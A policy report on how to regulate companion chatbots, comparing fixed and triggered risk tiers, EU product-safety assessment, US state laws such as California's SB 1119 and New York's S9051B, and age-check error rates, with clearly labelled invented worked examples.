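In a periodic review, the regulator reconsiders the tiers on set dates, as the European Commission must do every year for the AI Act's lists. Providers therefore know when a change might come. But if a harm appears the week after a review, the regulator doesn't consider it until the next one, and a review achieves little if nobody has collected new evidence in the meantime.

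A triggered review starts after a specified event, such as a safety signal. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, find it unclear what information would lead the EU to add or remove a high-risk use. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because no set of detailed rules can anticipate every contingency. By contrast, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives its top score for adaptability to laws that name triggers for review. But its triggers are advances in technology, and a chatbot can start harming more people without any such advance if more vulnerable people begin to use it.

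A regulator can move a use case to a higher tier provisionally, before the evidence is complete, and the use case drops back unless the regulator confirms the change. Similarly, under American drug law, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can put a substance in schedule I, the strictest category, without meeting some of the usual requirements if it finds an "imminent hazard to the public safety". The agency must publish its grounds at least 30 days beforehand, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. The order ends after two years, or earlier if the full scheduling procedure finishes. According to a DEA notice on three synthetic drugs, the agency can extend an order by up to a year while that procedure is under way.

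Unlike a new street drug, a companion chatbot may have millions of lawful users, some of whom benefit from it. A provisional tier for these chatbots should therefore impose only some of the high-risk duties.

### A trigger rule, step by step

A regulator could combine all three designs. This invented rule borrows some of its time limits from the drug law and would operate alongside the yearly review:

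| Step | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Reports on one subgroup pass a published statistical test, or an event on a short list occurs, such as the suicide of a minor | Monthly check |
| Investigation | Staff remove duplicates, read the cases and look for the same pattern in similar products | 3 months |
| Interim duty | If staff cannot explain the signal away, providers owe a few of the high-risk duties after 30 days' notice | 2 years |
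| Decision | The regulator compares the risk with that of uses already in the higher tier, and confirms or ends the change | Before the 2 years are up |
| Expiry | Without a decision, the interim duties lapse | One extension of up to a year |

Suppose that on 1 March the regulator finds the signal described earlier, in which six of 40 reports about minors who used a hypothetical companion chatbot concerned self-harm. This time, investigators find only one duplicate report. Removing it lowers the reporting odds ratio from 5.7 to 4.8, and the signal remains.

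The investigators then look at rival companion chatbots. If only one product stood out, its design might be at fault, and the regulator should deal with its provider rather than impose duties on the whole industry. Suppose three of the product's four main rivals show a similar pattern. The regulator publishes its grounds on 1 June, and the interim duties begin on 1 July. All providers of companion chatbots must then report serious incidents along with the user's age band, state how many users they have in each band, and test how their products reply to minors in distress.

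Over the next 18 months, researchers follow 6,000 teenagers who use companion chatbots and 6,000 similar teenagers who don't. Within a year, 90 of the users and 60 of the others hurt themselves. If the groups were otherwise alike, the chatbots caused about 30 extra cases, or one for every 200 users, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 110. The invented threshold for the high-risk tier was 1 in 1,000, so the regulator confirms the change. If 62 users had hurt themselves instead of 90, the regulator would have had no good reason to confirm the change.

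The expiry date stops a temporary measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but it also gives providers a reason to stall. A provider that supplies its user figures late might delay the study until the duties lapse. The rule should therefore pause the countdown to expiry while a provider withholds data that the regulator has requested.

### False alarms and delay

Any trigger draws a sharp line through something that varies by degrees, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes of regulatory thresholds in general. Suppose a regulator watches 100 use cases in the lower tier, five of which are dangerous enough to belong in the higher one. It checks them once a year and can choose between two triggers:

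| | Sensitive trigger | Strict trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of flagging a dangerous use case | 80% | 30% |
| Yearly chance of flagging a safe use case | 20% | 2% |
| False alarms in the first year | 19 | About 2 |
| Average wait before flagging a dangerous use case | 1.25 years | 3.3 years |

With the sensitive trigger, 19 of the 23 alarms expected in the first year are false. If each false alarm leads to duties costing €1 per user for a million users, together they cost €19 million a year. The strict trigger avoids most of this cost but takes about two years longer to flag a dangerous use case. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million users, the high-risk duties would have prevented about 55 serious harms a year, so about 115 preventable harms would occur during the extra wait.

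The regulator can reduce both errors by using the sensitive trigger only to start investigations. Suppose investigators clear nine in ten of the safe use cases it flags but also wrongly clear one in ten of the dangerous ones, which the trigger may flag again the next year. Only about two safe use cases a year would then face interim duties, and a dangerous one would face them after an average of about 1.4 years. The regulator would need enough staff for 23 investigations in the first year.

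A trigger based on the number of incidents would be especially unreliable. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which US users sought support over suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage them. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but their estimate of the number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025.

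Six of the 2025 entries were individual cases, so nearly all of that rise must come from entries that cover many conversations. One of those entries drew on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. A trigger based on this count might go off because a company disclosed its figures, which would give other companies a reason to withhold theirs.

Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and use separately. If harmful conversations double while use triples, the harm per use falls by a third. They class this as "mitigating", which calls for continued monitoring but no urgent action. When the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they don't classify the trend. A trigger rule also needs the option of leaving a trend unclassified, since otherwise the regulator has to treat very poor data as evidence of either danger or safety.

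Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early on limited information, because by the time the evidence is good, intervention may no longer work. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which helps most before the disease has spread. Self-harm among chatbot users doesn't spread in the same way, so a late safeguard would still protect next year's users. Their argument is stronger for emotional dependence, because after three years many users may be so attached to their chatbots that restricting the chatbots would itself cause distress.

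### The case for fixed tiers

Providers can plan around a tier that doesn't change. Kaplow's (1997) economic analysis, *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes rules, whose content is set before anyone acts, from standards, whose content is set afterwards. For example, a rule might list the substances that firms may not release into the water supply, while a standard would ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide which substances count. The rule takes more work to write because someone has to study the substances first, but every firm can then look up the answer. That extra work is therefore worthwhile for conduct that occurs often, while standards suit situations that rarely recur.

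Companion chatbots have many providers and millions of users, so this argument favours a rule, though not necessarily a permanent one. Kaplow points out that legislators often revise detailed rules such as tax codes. The prospect of change makes a rule less useful, but people still benefit from its guidance in the meantime. Providers can also predict changes better from a published trigger than from a general power to reconsider tiers. Fixed tiers offer less certainty than their defenders may suppose. Schnitzer and colleagues cite an analysis of biometric identification systems which found that some uses did not clearly fit into one of the AI Act's categories.

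Kaplow also doubts that the law should shield firms from the risk of change. A firm that sees a 50% chance that its product will be banned as dangerous will invest less in it. He considers this efficient, because if the product does prove dangerous, equipment that can only make that product is wasted for society as well as for the firm. Exempting existing products, as the AI Act does for systems sold before the high-risk duties apply, weakens the incentive to hold back and lets the danger continue. But his argument works best when the law changes because the regulator has learned something about the product, since a provider can respond to that evidence by making its chatbot safer. It is weaker when the law changes because of an election, since the provider can't respond to that in the same way.

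Courts can also review fixed tiers more easily, because a judge can compare a system's intended purpose with the list in Annex III but would find it harder to decide whether new evidence justified a change of tier. A numerical trigger helps, because the judge can check whether the regulator did the arithmetic correctly and met the time limits. But the number depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate. *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2016) describes choices about which risks take priority as "inescapably normative and political". This is a good reason for the legislature to set the trigger and leave the regulator to apply it.

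A regulator needs less information to run a fixed scheme than a trigger, because legislators assess each use case once. For a trigger, the regulator needs a steady supply of reports and user figures, and the AI Act does little to provide these for chatbots outside the high-risk tier. The reports that the Act requires go to different authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them.

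Finally, if a regulator can lower a tier, firms have a reason to keep asking. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk-Based Regulation*, describe the pressure on British financial regulators before the 2007–9 financial crisis. The government praised "light touch" regulation, and the heads of the Financial Services Authority and the Bank of England later told a parliamentary committee that they would have met hostility if they had restrained the banks. Pressure can also push tiers up. An interview in The Regulatory Review's *Risk-Based Regulatory Regimes* describes how regulators classify risks as higher because they fear something going wrong while they are in charge.

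A movable tier might therefore fall gradually while business is good and rise suddenly after a death makes the news. Fixed tiers are steadier because changing them takes legislation, though the EU still narrowed the high-risk tier and postponed the duties attached to it in July 2026.

### Products that change and firms that adapt

The main argument against fixed tiers is that AI systems change after release. A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, and the chatbot's replies to people in crisis may get much better or worse. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, as a model for handling these changes. DO-330 defines which changes to a tool require a new approval, and the applicant has to prove that a change doesn't need one. Under a similar rule, a chatbot provider would retest its product after every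 update unless it could show that the update didn't affect replies to people in distress. Retesting might catch a fault before it harmed anyone, but it covers one product at a time and would not change the tier of the use case.

Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that firms may also split or rebrand systems to avoid regulatory thresholds without making them much safer. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but firms have a clear incentive to do it. If companion chatbots were classified as high-risk, for example, a provider could relaunch its product as a journalling assistant without changing the conversations.

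A regulator with movable tiers could add journalling assistants later, but it would always lag behind new products. A broader definition would work better. DEA (2017) gave notice of a temporary order covering fentanyl-related substances as a class, whereas a list of named molecules could have missed the next variant. A comparable definition for chatbots would cover any system that people use for continuing emotional interaction, whatever its provider calls it. It would also cover general-purpose assistants, and so affect many people who only want help with letters.

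Providers could also design their products to avoid the trigger. If three reports are enough for a signal, a provider might split its chatbot into several apps with two reports each, or stop asking for users' ages so that nobody could tell which reports involve minors. Kaplow notes that specifying a law in advance can make it easier to evade, especially in tax law. The regulator could respond by pooling reports on products that share a model and by inspecting some products at random.

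Random inspections can also find harms that the trigger doesn't count. Black and Baldwin call regulators' commitment to an old set of risk indicators "model myopia". Before the financial crisis, regulators assumed that packaging loans into securities spread risk safely, and missed the dangerous concentrations that resulted. A trigger that counts self-harm would similarly miss the man who became dependent on his chatbot after moving to a strange city. Inspectors might find him, but only if they look beyond the regulator's usual list of risks.

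### One tier for every user

Suppose the study that led the regulator to confirm the higher tier had also followed adults and found no extra self-harm among them. The commuter's chatbot would still become high-risk, because the tier applies to the whole use case.

A regulator that relied on the average risk across all users might never have moved the tier. A provider could also get a lower tier by advertising to contented adults, since each new low-risk user brings the average down. The regulator could make this harder by lowering a tier only when the risk falls well below the threshold.

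Kaplow separates when a law's content is decided from how precisely the law distinguishes between cases. Dynamic classification improves the timing by letting a regulator correct a tier that legislators chose with too little evidence. Protecting the 14-year-old boy without burdening the commuter requires more precision. The regulator would have to split the use case by user, as the FDA did when it put the same ECT machine in different classes for different patients.

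## Setting duties by user group

A user-group rule makes a provider's duties depend on the group a user belongs to, such as people under 18. A regulator could then require more protection for the 14-year-old boy without changing the commuter's chatbot. The regulator first has to identify which groups need extra protection, and EU authorities already have a method for doing this with consumer products.

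EU product safety law covers companion chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) list chatbots among the software the law applies to, and include depression, anxiety and poor sleep among the harms. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must analyse its risks, paying particular attention to people in vulnerable situations, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. It must also report accidents in which using the product led to a death or seriously affected someone's health.

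So a provider whose chatbot is outside the AI Act's high-risk tier still has safety duties, which weakens the argument that no other law makes up for the low tier. But the guidelines are not binding, and the General Product Safety Regulation sets no specific requirements for chatbots. Where no European or national standard applies, the provider has to work out for itself how to make a companion safe for the boy.

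### How EU authorities assess a risky product

When a national authority finds a dangerous product, it estimates the level of risk before alerting other countries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019) set out a method:

1. Describe an injury scenario, the sequence of events through which the product could hurt someone.
2. Decide what type of consumer the scenario involves.
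3. Rate the severity of the injury from 1, which first aid can treat, to 4, which is or could be fatal.
4. Estimate the probability of each event and multiply the probabilities.
5. Look up the result in a grid that combines severity and probability. The risk is low, medium, high or serious.

BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a guide from Germany's federal workplace safety institute, assesses a hammer with a weak head. The head has a 1 in 10 chance of breaking and, if it breaks, a 1 in 10 chance that a piece hits the user. That piece has a 1 in 3 chance of hitting the user's head and, if it does, a 1 in 20 chance of hitting an eye. The combined probability is 1 in 6,000. Losing the sight of one eye has a severity of 3, so the risk is high.

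The 2019 method distinguished three types of consumer:

| Type | Who belongs to it |
|---|---|
| Very vulnerable | Children up to 36 months, and people with extensive and complex disabilities |
| Vulnerable | Older children up to 14, people with reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities, and people who lack experience and knowledge |
| Other | Everyone else |

An assessor normally started with the intended user. If the risk level came out below the top one but the product might be more dangerous than that, the Commission told the assessor to repeat the assessment for other consumers, particularly children. The product's risk was the highest level found in any scenario. The Commission also warned against considering only the most vulnerable people, since they may be very unlikely to get hurt. For instance, a toddler who can't start a chainsaw may be in less danger from it than an adult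 who can.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) contains the current rules, which have applied since December 2024. It keeps the scenarios, the four levels of severity and the principle that the highest risk counts. It drops the table of consumer types, but assessors must still consider how severity varies with "the type of user". A few groups also appear in a list of products, such as toys with small parts for children under 36 months, that authorities can presume to be seriously dangerous.

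### One chatbot and two consumers

The same method works for a companion chatbot. In this example the probabilities are invented, and each one assumes that the earlier events have happened:

| Event during the chatbot's lifetime | 14-year-old | Adult commuter |
|---|---|---|
| The user comes to rely on nightly conversations | 1 in 5 | 1 in 50 |
| In a crisis, the user tells the chatbot about wanting to hurt themselves | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
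| The chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The user suffers a life-threatening injury that a better reply would have prevented | 1 in 10 | 1 in 20 |
| Overall probability | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Risk level at severity 4 | Serious | Medium |

An assessor who considered only the commuter would rate the chatbot as a medium risk. Considering a 14-year-old user as well raises the rating to serious. Because the rating is not an average across users, signing up more contented adults would not lower it. The number of users matters later, when the authority decides what to do about the risk.

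Changing one of these estimates can change the rating. If the last probability for the 14-year-old were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10, the overall figure would be 1 in 50,000 and the rating would drop to high. The 2019 guidelines recommended changing the estimates in this way to see whether the rating stays the same. An engineer can test the metal in a hammer, but researchers would need studies of teenagers to replace the guesses about how they respond to a chatbot.

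The method also fits some users poorly. The table of vulnerable consumers stopped at age 14, so a 15-year-old counted as vulnerable only for some other reason. The table did not include bereavement, though the Commission accepted that ordinary consumers can become vulnerable in particular situations, such as when they cannot read a warning in a foreign language. Severity is also hard to rate for the man who grew dependent on his chatbot. He may function badly for more than six months, which suggests level 3, but that level normally involves a hospital stay.

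The assessment produces one rating for the whole product, but authorities can respond differently to products with the same rating. They might require a warning, a design change or a recall. The manufacturer never needs to know which of its customers are children. American states have taken a different approach, in which the provider often does need to know.

### California: check ages or protect everyone

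California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Eichen and Leong, two lawyers at ZwillGen, explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the statute covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. The definition probably includes some general-purpose assistants, such as the one the widow uses.

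The law gives providers, which it calls operators, a choice. They can determine each user's age, or they can give everyone the protections for minors. A provider that checks ages may also exclude minors, in which case it avoids most of the other duties. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires a provider that admits minors to set these defaults, which only a parent can change:

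- The chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into another, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17.
- It sends no push notifications.
- A single session lasts no more than one hour, and total use no more than two hours a day.

Providers must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a minor, encouraging the minor to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering them excessively. If a provider finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, unless that might put the minor in serious danger, or give the minor a direct way to contact a crisis line.

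Before launching a chatbot or changing it substantially, the provider must assess its risks to minors. The assessment covers reasonably foreseeable physical harm, but it covers psychological harm only if that harm would be severe and foreseeable in a "reasonable child". If courts take this to mean a typical child, a provider might find its chatbot acceptable even if it badly affects children who are already depressed.

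Whatever the user's age, every provider must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users in danger to crisis services. Providers must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If the provider checks ages, SB 1119 requires little else for the manic woman or the man who has become dependent.

### New York: treat unknown users as minors

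New York's law, S9051B, restricts particular features instead of requiring a general assessment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, according to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill's text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 categories of unsafe feature. They include:

- suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions
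- claiming a personal or professional relationship with the user
- presenting replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals
- flattering the user
- asking about the user's emotions without being prompted
- using personal or health information from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours ago
- promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or drug abuse
- encouraging secrecy or isolation
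- producing sexually explicit content

A provider may offer these features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. If nobody has checked the commuter's age, the provider must therefore withhold the features from him, as it would from the boy. The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for customer service, narrow research or technical tools, and internal business systems. A general-purpose assistant that can discuss both schoolwork and personal problems is not exempt.

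The two laws affect the report's familiar users as follows:

| Law and age check | The 14-year-old boy | The commuter and the widow |
|---|---|---|
| California, ages checked | Protections for minors, or no access | The protections that apply to all users |
| California, same protections for all | Protections for minors | Also the protections for minors, though the provider can change the defaults once it knows they are adults |
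| New York, adult status established | Does not apply | No restrictions under S9051B |
| New York, age unknown | None of the listed features | None of the listed features |

California's second option would limit the widow to two hours a day until the provider knew she was an adult. A provider that checked her age would not have to limit her at all. She might sleep better with the limit, but she would have it only because the provider chose not to check ages, since neither law considers her bereavement.

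Limiting what chatbots remember is a safeguard that might backfire. Suppose the boy mentions on Monday that he has been cutting himself, and on Tuesday asks how to hide marks on his arms. New York bars the chatbot from using Monday's conversation to understand the question. California's ban on memory does not cover information needed to keep a child safe, which seems the better rule. In the study by Kempermann and colleagues, chatbots gave vulnerable people safer advice when they knew more about them. But remembering confidences may help make a companion hard to leave, which is a reason to restrict memory for other purposes.

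Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that New York's categories are broadly worded and that it is unclear where ordinary responsiveness becomes prohibited behaviour. When a chatbot congratulates a pupil on solving an equation, it can be hard to tell whether this is flattery or accurate feedback. Because penalties can be up to $25,000 per violation, a cautious provider might make its chatbot's replies colder than the law requires or exclude minors altogether.

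### What the other states require

By September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require providers to tell users they are talking to AI and to refer them to help if they show signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Both duties apply to adults as well as minors.

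Ten of the states also required extra protection for minors, and New York became the eleventh when it passed S9051B. Most of the laws apply these protections when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This avoids checking everyone's age but gives providers an incentive to learn as little as possible about their users. Colorado goes further and requires commercially reasonable methods of estimating age. Georgia also requires such methods, but only in proportion to the risk of sexually explicit content.

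Connecticut comes closest to regulating what a chatbot can do, regardless of what its provider intends. It forbids a provider from offering minors a companion chatbot if the provider could reasonably foresee that it was capable of certain harmful interactions. Almost any generative chatbot can occasionally misbehave, so the law's reach will depend largely on how courts interpret "capable". Oregon requires providers to use clinical best practices when deciding how a chatbot should respond to users, adults as well as minors, who remain suicidal after being referred to help.

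Courts may decide how far states can go. Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* that NetChoice, a technology trade group, has sued to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act on free speech grounds. That act governs social media feeds, but S9051B borrows its approved methods of checking age. If a court blocked those methods, S9051B would still require a reasonable alternative. The same constitutional objection might apply to the alternative, though, and a law about what chatbots may say raises its own free speech questions.

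Recent rulings have favoured some age restrictions. In *netchoice*, a collection of articles by Masnick and Gellis, Masnick criticises a federal appeals court's June 2026 decision in favour of Ohio's social media law for minors. He had warned that an earlier Supreme Court ruling, which accepted age verification for pornographic sites, would be applied more widely. Courts have not yet settled whether the reasoning extends to a chatbot that helps with homework.

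Florida is seeking a similar result without a chatbot statute. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors. If the court agreed, the boy would lose access to the whole product, including the parts that California and New York would let him keep.

### How often age checks get it wrong

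Age assurance means establishing or estimating a user's age. The simplest method is to ask, but European tests of Replika, Character.AI and My AI showed that users can easily give a false age. New York accepts a user's own statement only if the user claims to be a minor.

California will rely mainly on the user's device. Eichen and Leong explain that operating systems must collect the user's age when someone sets up an account and pass an age bracket to the app. This is cheap and reveals little about the user, but it depends on who set up the account. If the boy borrows his mother's tablet, the chatbot may receive a signal that he is an adult. Providers may need another method for chatbots in a web browser, and the state's proposed rules include facial analysis and government identification.

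Software that estimates age from a face makes errors in both directions. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best result on a large set of visa photographs was an average error of about three years. Suppose a provider's software does equally well for everyone and its errors follow a bell curve. The provider can treat users as adults if they look at least 18, or it can require them to look at least 25:

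| Actual age and error | Must look 18 | Must look 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 14, treated as an adult | 14% | 0.2% |
| Aged 16, treated as an adult | 30% | 0.8% |
| Aged 20, treated as a minor | 30% | 91% |
| Aged 30, treated as a minor | 0.1% | 9% |

Raising the threshold protects nearly all the minors but misclassifies most 20-year-olds as minors. The provider can offer those users a second check, such as an identity document, so the burden falls mainly on young adults and people without suitable documents. Real errors do not follow a bell curve exactly, and they may be larger for some groups than others. The calculation still shows why a method with an average error of three years can tell a child from a pensioner but is poor at telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

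A failed check may also leave a child worse off than no check at all. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines give the example of plastic protectors that parents put in electrical sockets. A faulty protector can come out with a plug without the parent noticing. The Commission estimated that a child would then be unattended half the time, compared with 1% of the time near a socket with no protector. It estimated that the overall chance of electrocution was four and a half times as high with the faulty protector. Parents who believe a chatbot's age check works may similarly stop asking who their child is talking to.

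### Privacy and lost access

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against checking every user's age. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, she accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation. But she thinks legislators have copied methods from social media laws, and that these methods inconvenience adults, force companies to collect more personal data and cut children off from useful tools. She also opposes time limits, content restrictions and vague definitions of harm.

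The privacy objection is particularly serious for companion chatbots, because people tell them things they would not post on social media. If a provider held both the widow's identity document and her conversations about her husband, she could suffer great damage if the data leaked. New York's legislators tried to reduce this danger by requiring providers to delete age-check data immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and by barring them from using it for anything else. Providers must also offer at least one method that either avoids government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the provider. A face scan would satisfy the first condition, so this does not guarantee anonymity.

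Ambrose would instead have Congress require devices to offer a "child flag" that parents could choose to turn on. A parent would set it once, and apps that serve age-restricted content would have to check for it. The flag resembles California's age signal, but because it is optional, it wouldn't protect children whose parents never turn it on, and they may include some of the children in most danger. In effect, Ambrose would treat a user of unknown age as an adult, while New York treats that user as a minor. The better default depends on how much harm the protections prevent and how much they take away from adults.

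Her objection to time limits has some support, since the trials of ChatGPT and Replika give no reason to choose two hours over one or four. California's figures are best read as cautious guesses that a parent can overrule. Her advice not to "scapegoat sycophancy" is less persuasive, because an agreeable chatbot could be dangerous for someone with a delusion or a suicide plan.

Business groups objected that the laws would reach too far. The Business Council, a New York employers' group, warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, its memo on an earlier version of the bill, that the bill would effectively ban minors from educational and general-purpose tools. The final law does not ban minors from any chatbot, and a provider can comply by removing the listed features. But a company with few young customers might find it cheaper to turn them away.

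According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, trade associations called the bill's duties too prescriptive, and one group said they would cost startups disproportionately. The enacted law exempts providers with less than $500 million in yearly revenue from its independent audits until 2032, but they must still meet its other duties. A small companion app can be more dangerous to each user than a large assistant.

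Much of the harm from excluding teenagers would fall on those who benefit from chatbots. A lonely 16-year-old might practise a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with his father. If the provider excludes him, he may talk to someone better, talk to nobody or find a less careful product. Several studies found that doctors treated fewer depressed young people after the American warnings on antidepressants, which is a reason to measure what happens to excluded teenagers. California's law does not credit providers for benefits they preserve, and its audits cover compliance but not what happened to the children who left.

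Legislators reply that the danger is too serious to leave to parents and companies. At the signing in New York, Hochul described a letter from a mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after long use of a chatbot. He had told the chatbot about his intentions but had not told his parents. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who sponsored the bill, said AI companies had profited from giving chatbots to minors. The boy's case is quite a good argument against Ambrose's preference for parental controls, because parents cannot respond to something they don't know about.

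But the story supports some provisions better than others. A ban on chatbots encouraging suicide needs little further evidence, since it takes nothing valuable from anyone. A ban on chatbots presenting personal opinions or asking unprompted about feelings could remove benefits as well as harms. In the Replika trial, adults who found the chatbot more humanlike tended to report better effects on their relationships. Teenagers may respond differently, so legislators would need studies of teenagers to know whether these bans help.

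Congress has left most of this to the states. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026, and several federal ones. The CHATBOT Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April, would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and notifications. A federal law could spare providers from following different rules in each state, though one built on parental controls would not protect adults.

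### The adults an age rule leaves out

Consider again the invented chatbot with a million users, 20,000 of whom are vulnerable. The provider's new duties cost €1 per user and halve everyone's risk. Suppose now that 100,000 of the users are minors and that 5,000 of those minors are in the vulnerable group:

| | Duties for all users | Duties for minors only |
|---|---|---|
| Users covered | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
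| Serious harms prevented in a year | About 55 | About 13 |
| Cost of the duties | €1,000,000 | €100,000 |
| Cost per harm prevented, without age checks | About €18,000 | About €7,700 |

Covering only minors costs less than half as much for each harm prevented, but it misses about three-quarters of the preventable harm because most of the vulnerable users are adults. It also requires the provider to check the ages of all one million users. If each check costs more than about 14 cents, counting the inconvenience and the loss of privacy, the age rule costs more for each harm prevented. This favours a cheap device signal over face scans, even if the signal makes more mistakes.

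A legislature can add other groups. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI interaction that singled out older people as well as minors. Providers would have to guide older users to name an emergency contact, and would have to notify that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. They could not offer older users a chatbot that simulated a relative.

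The emergency contact might help the widow if she is old enough to qualify. The ban would stop her from talking to an imitation of her husband, which could prevent a painful dependence or take away something she values. Neither rule would apply to a woman widowed at 45. The EU's 2019 table was more careful in one respect, since it counted people over 65 as vulnerable if their physical or mental capabilities had declined. But a provider can check a date of birth far more easily than it can measure that kind of decline.

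For some harms, diagnosis would be a more accurate basis for duties than age. But if Østergaard's warning to people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder became a rule for those users, providers would have to ask for medical records or rely on users to disclose an illness when doing so might mean losing access. Many would decline, and the woman in her first manic episode would have no diagnosis to disclose.

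A provider could avoid asking by giving everyone the same protections, as California allows. This would cover her, the widow and the man who became dependent after moving to a strange city. But the commuter's chatbot would also erase its memory of him each evening and stop after an hour, unless he proved his age and changed the settings. The widow and the dependent man could also change the settings once they had proved their age.

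## Adjusting protection to the user's situation during use

Situation-based protection strengthens or relaxes safeguards according to what an interaction shows about the user's current state. The provider doesn't have to know in advance who is vulnerable. The 14-year-old boy could get ordinary help with his homework until he wrote something that showed he needed more care, and the widow could get extra protection even though no age rule covers her.

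### Situations instead of groups

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* against restricting everyone and against restricting only listed groups. Blanket restrictions take away support that helps some lonely people. They also target particular sentences, although the harm often comes from a long run of replies that each look acceptable. Lists of groups have the faults that Luna and Levine described, and it is unclear which rule applies when groups overlap. Xu and colleagues imagine a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A provider with separate rules for old, ill and isolated users would have to apply either the strictest rule or the first that matches.

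They would regulate vulnerability situations instead. A vulnerability situation is a combination of four elements that makes a given kind of empathic reply more likely to cause serious harm:

- the user's condition, including mood, health, circumstances and history with the system
- the content of the conversation, such as signs of crisis or requests for intimacy
- the pattern the relationship is taking, such as growing dependence
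- the technical and institutional setting, such as lasting memory, constant availability or human oversight

On this account, the widow's bereavement is only one element of the danger. The danger grows if she also writes that nobody else understands her, has stopped seeing her friends, and uses an app that is available all night and agrees with her. The provider can't change her bereavement, but it controls most of the setting.

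Xu and colleagues describe five common situations, which can overlap:

| Situation | How an empathic reply can do harm | What the chatbot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Soothing words delay urgent help | In acute danger, interrupt and explain how to get emergency help |
| Emotional | Mirroring or endless reassurance feeds the distress | Acknowledge the feeling without amplifying it |
| Cognitive | Agreement makes a false belief look confirmed | Put accuracy before agreement |
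| Autonomy | The user's decisions gradually pass to the system | Show alternatives and support the user's own reasoning |
| Relational | The chatbot displaces other people | Claim no special bond and encourage other contacts |

The woman in the first week of a manic episode is probably in both a cognitive and an autonomy situation when she asks for help borrowing money. The chatbot should meet the requirements of both, starting with the most urgent.

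Group membership still counts as a starting presumption, which raises the level of protection before the conversation provides any evidence. It can also strengthen the response once a situation appears. Xu and colleagues only reject using it alone to decide who gets protection.

The presumption matters most for minors. A child might learn from thousands of pleasant conversations to expect a friend who never disagrees or gets tired, even though none of those conversations would contain a warning sign. A detector can't find this harm, so the provider still needs to know the user's age, despite the errors in age checks.

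The framework is a proposal about what chatbots should do, and Xu and colleagues accept that current systems do not reliably do all of it.

### Role-play companions and safeguards without a diagnosis

A safeguard that reacts to alarming words may flag the wrong users. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied role-play companions, chatbots that stay in character as, for example, a film villain or a romantic partner. After interviewing 16 users, they built a service with 500 popular characters. They then asked 102 adults in Australia who had used such companions before to chat on it for about ten minutes a day for a week. Participants reported their mood three times a day and completed a depression questionnaire at the start, after the week of chatting, and after another week without it.

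The researchers used an algorithm to sort participants by depression, loneliness and social anxiety, which produced a healthy group of 57 and three more vulnerable groups of 10, 12 and 23. Moderation software, whose results the researchers checked, flagged 24% of the healthy group's exchanges and 6% to 11% of the other groups'. Most flagged exchanges involved violence or harassment, such as a participant acting out a fight with an anime villain. A provider that treated frequent flags as a sign of vulnerability would therefore focus on healthy people who were role-playing.

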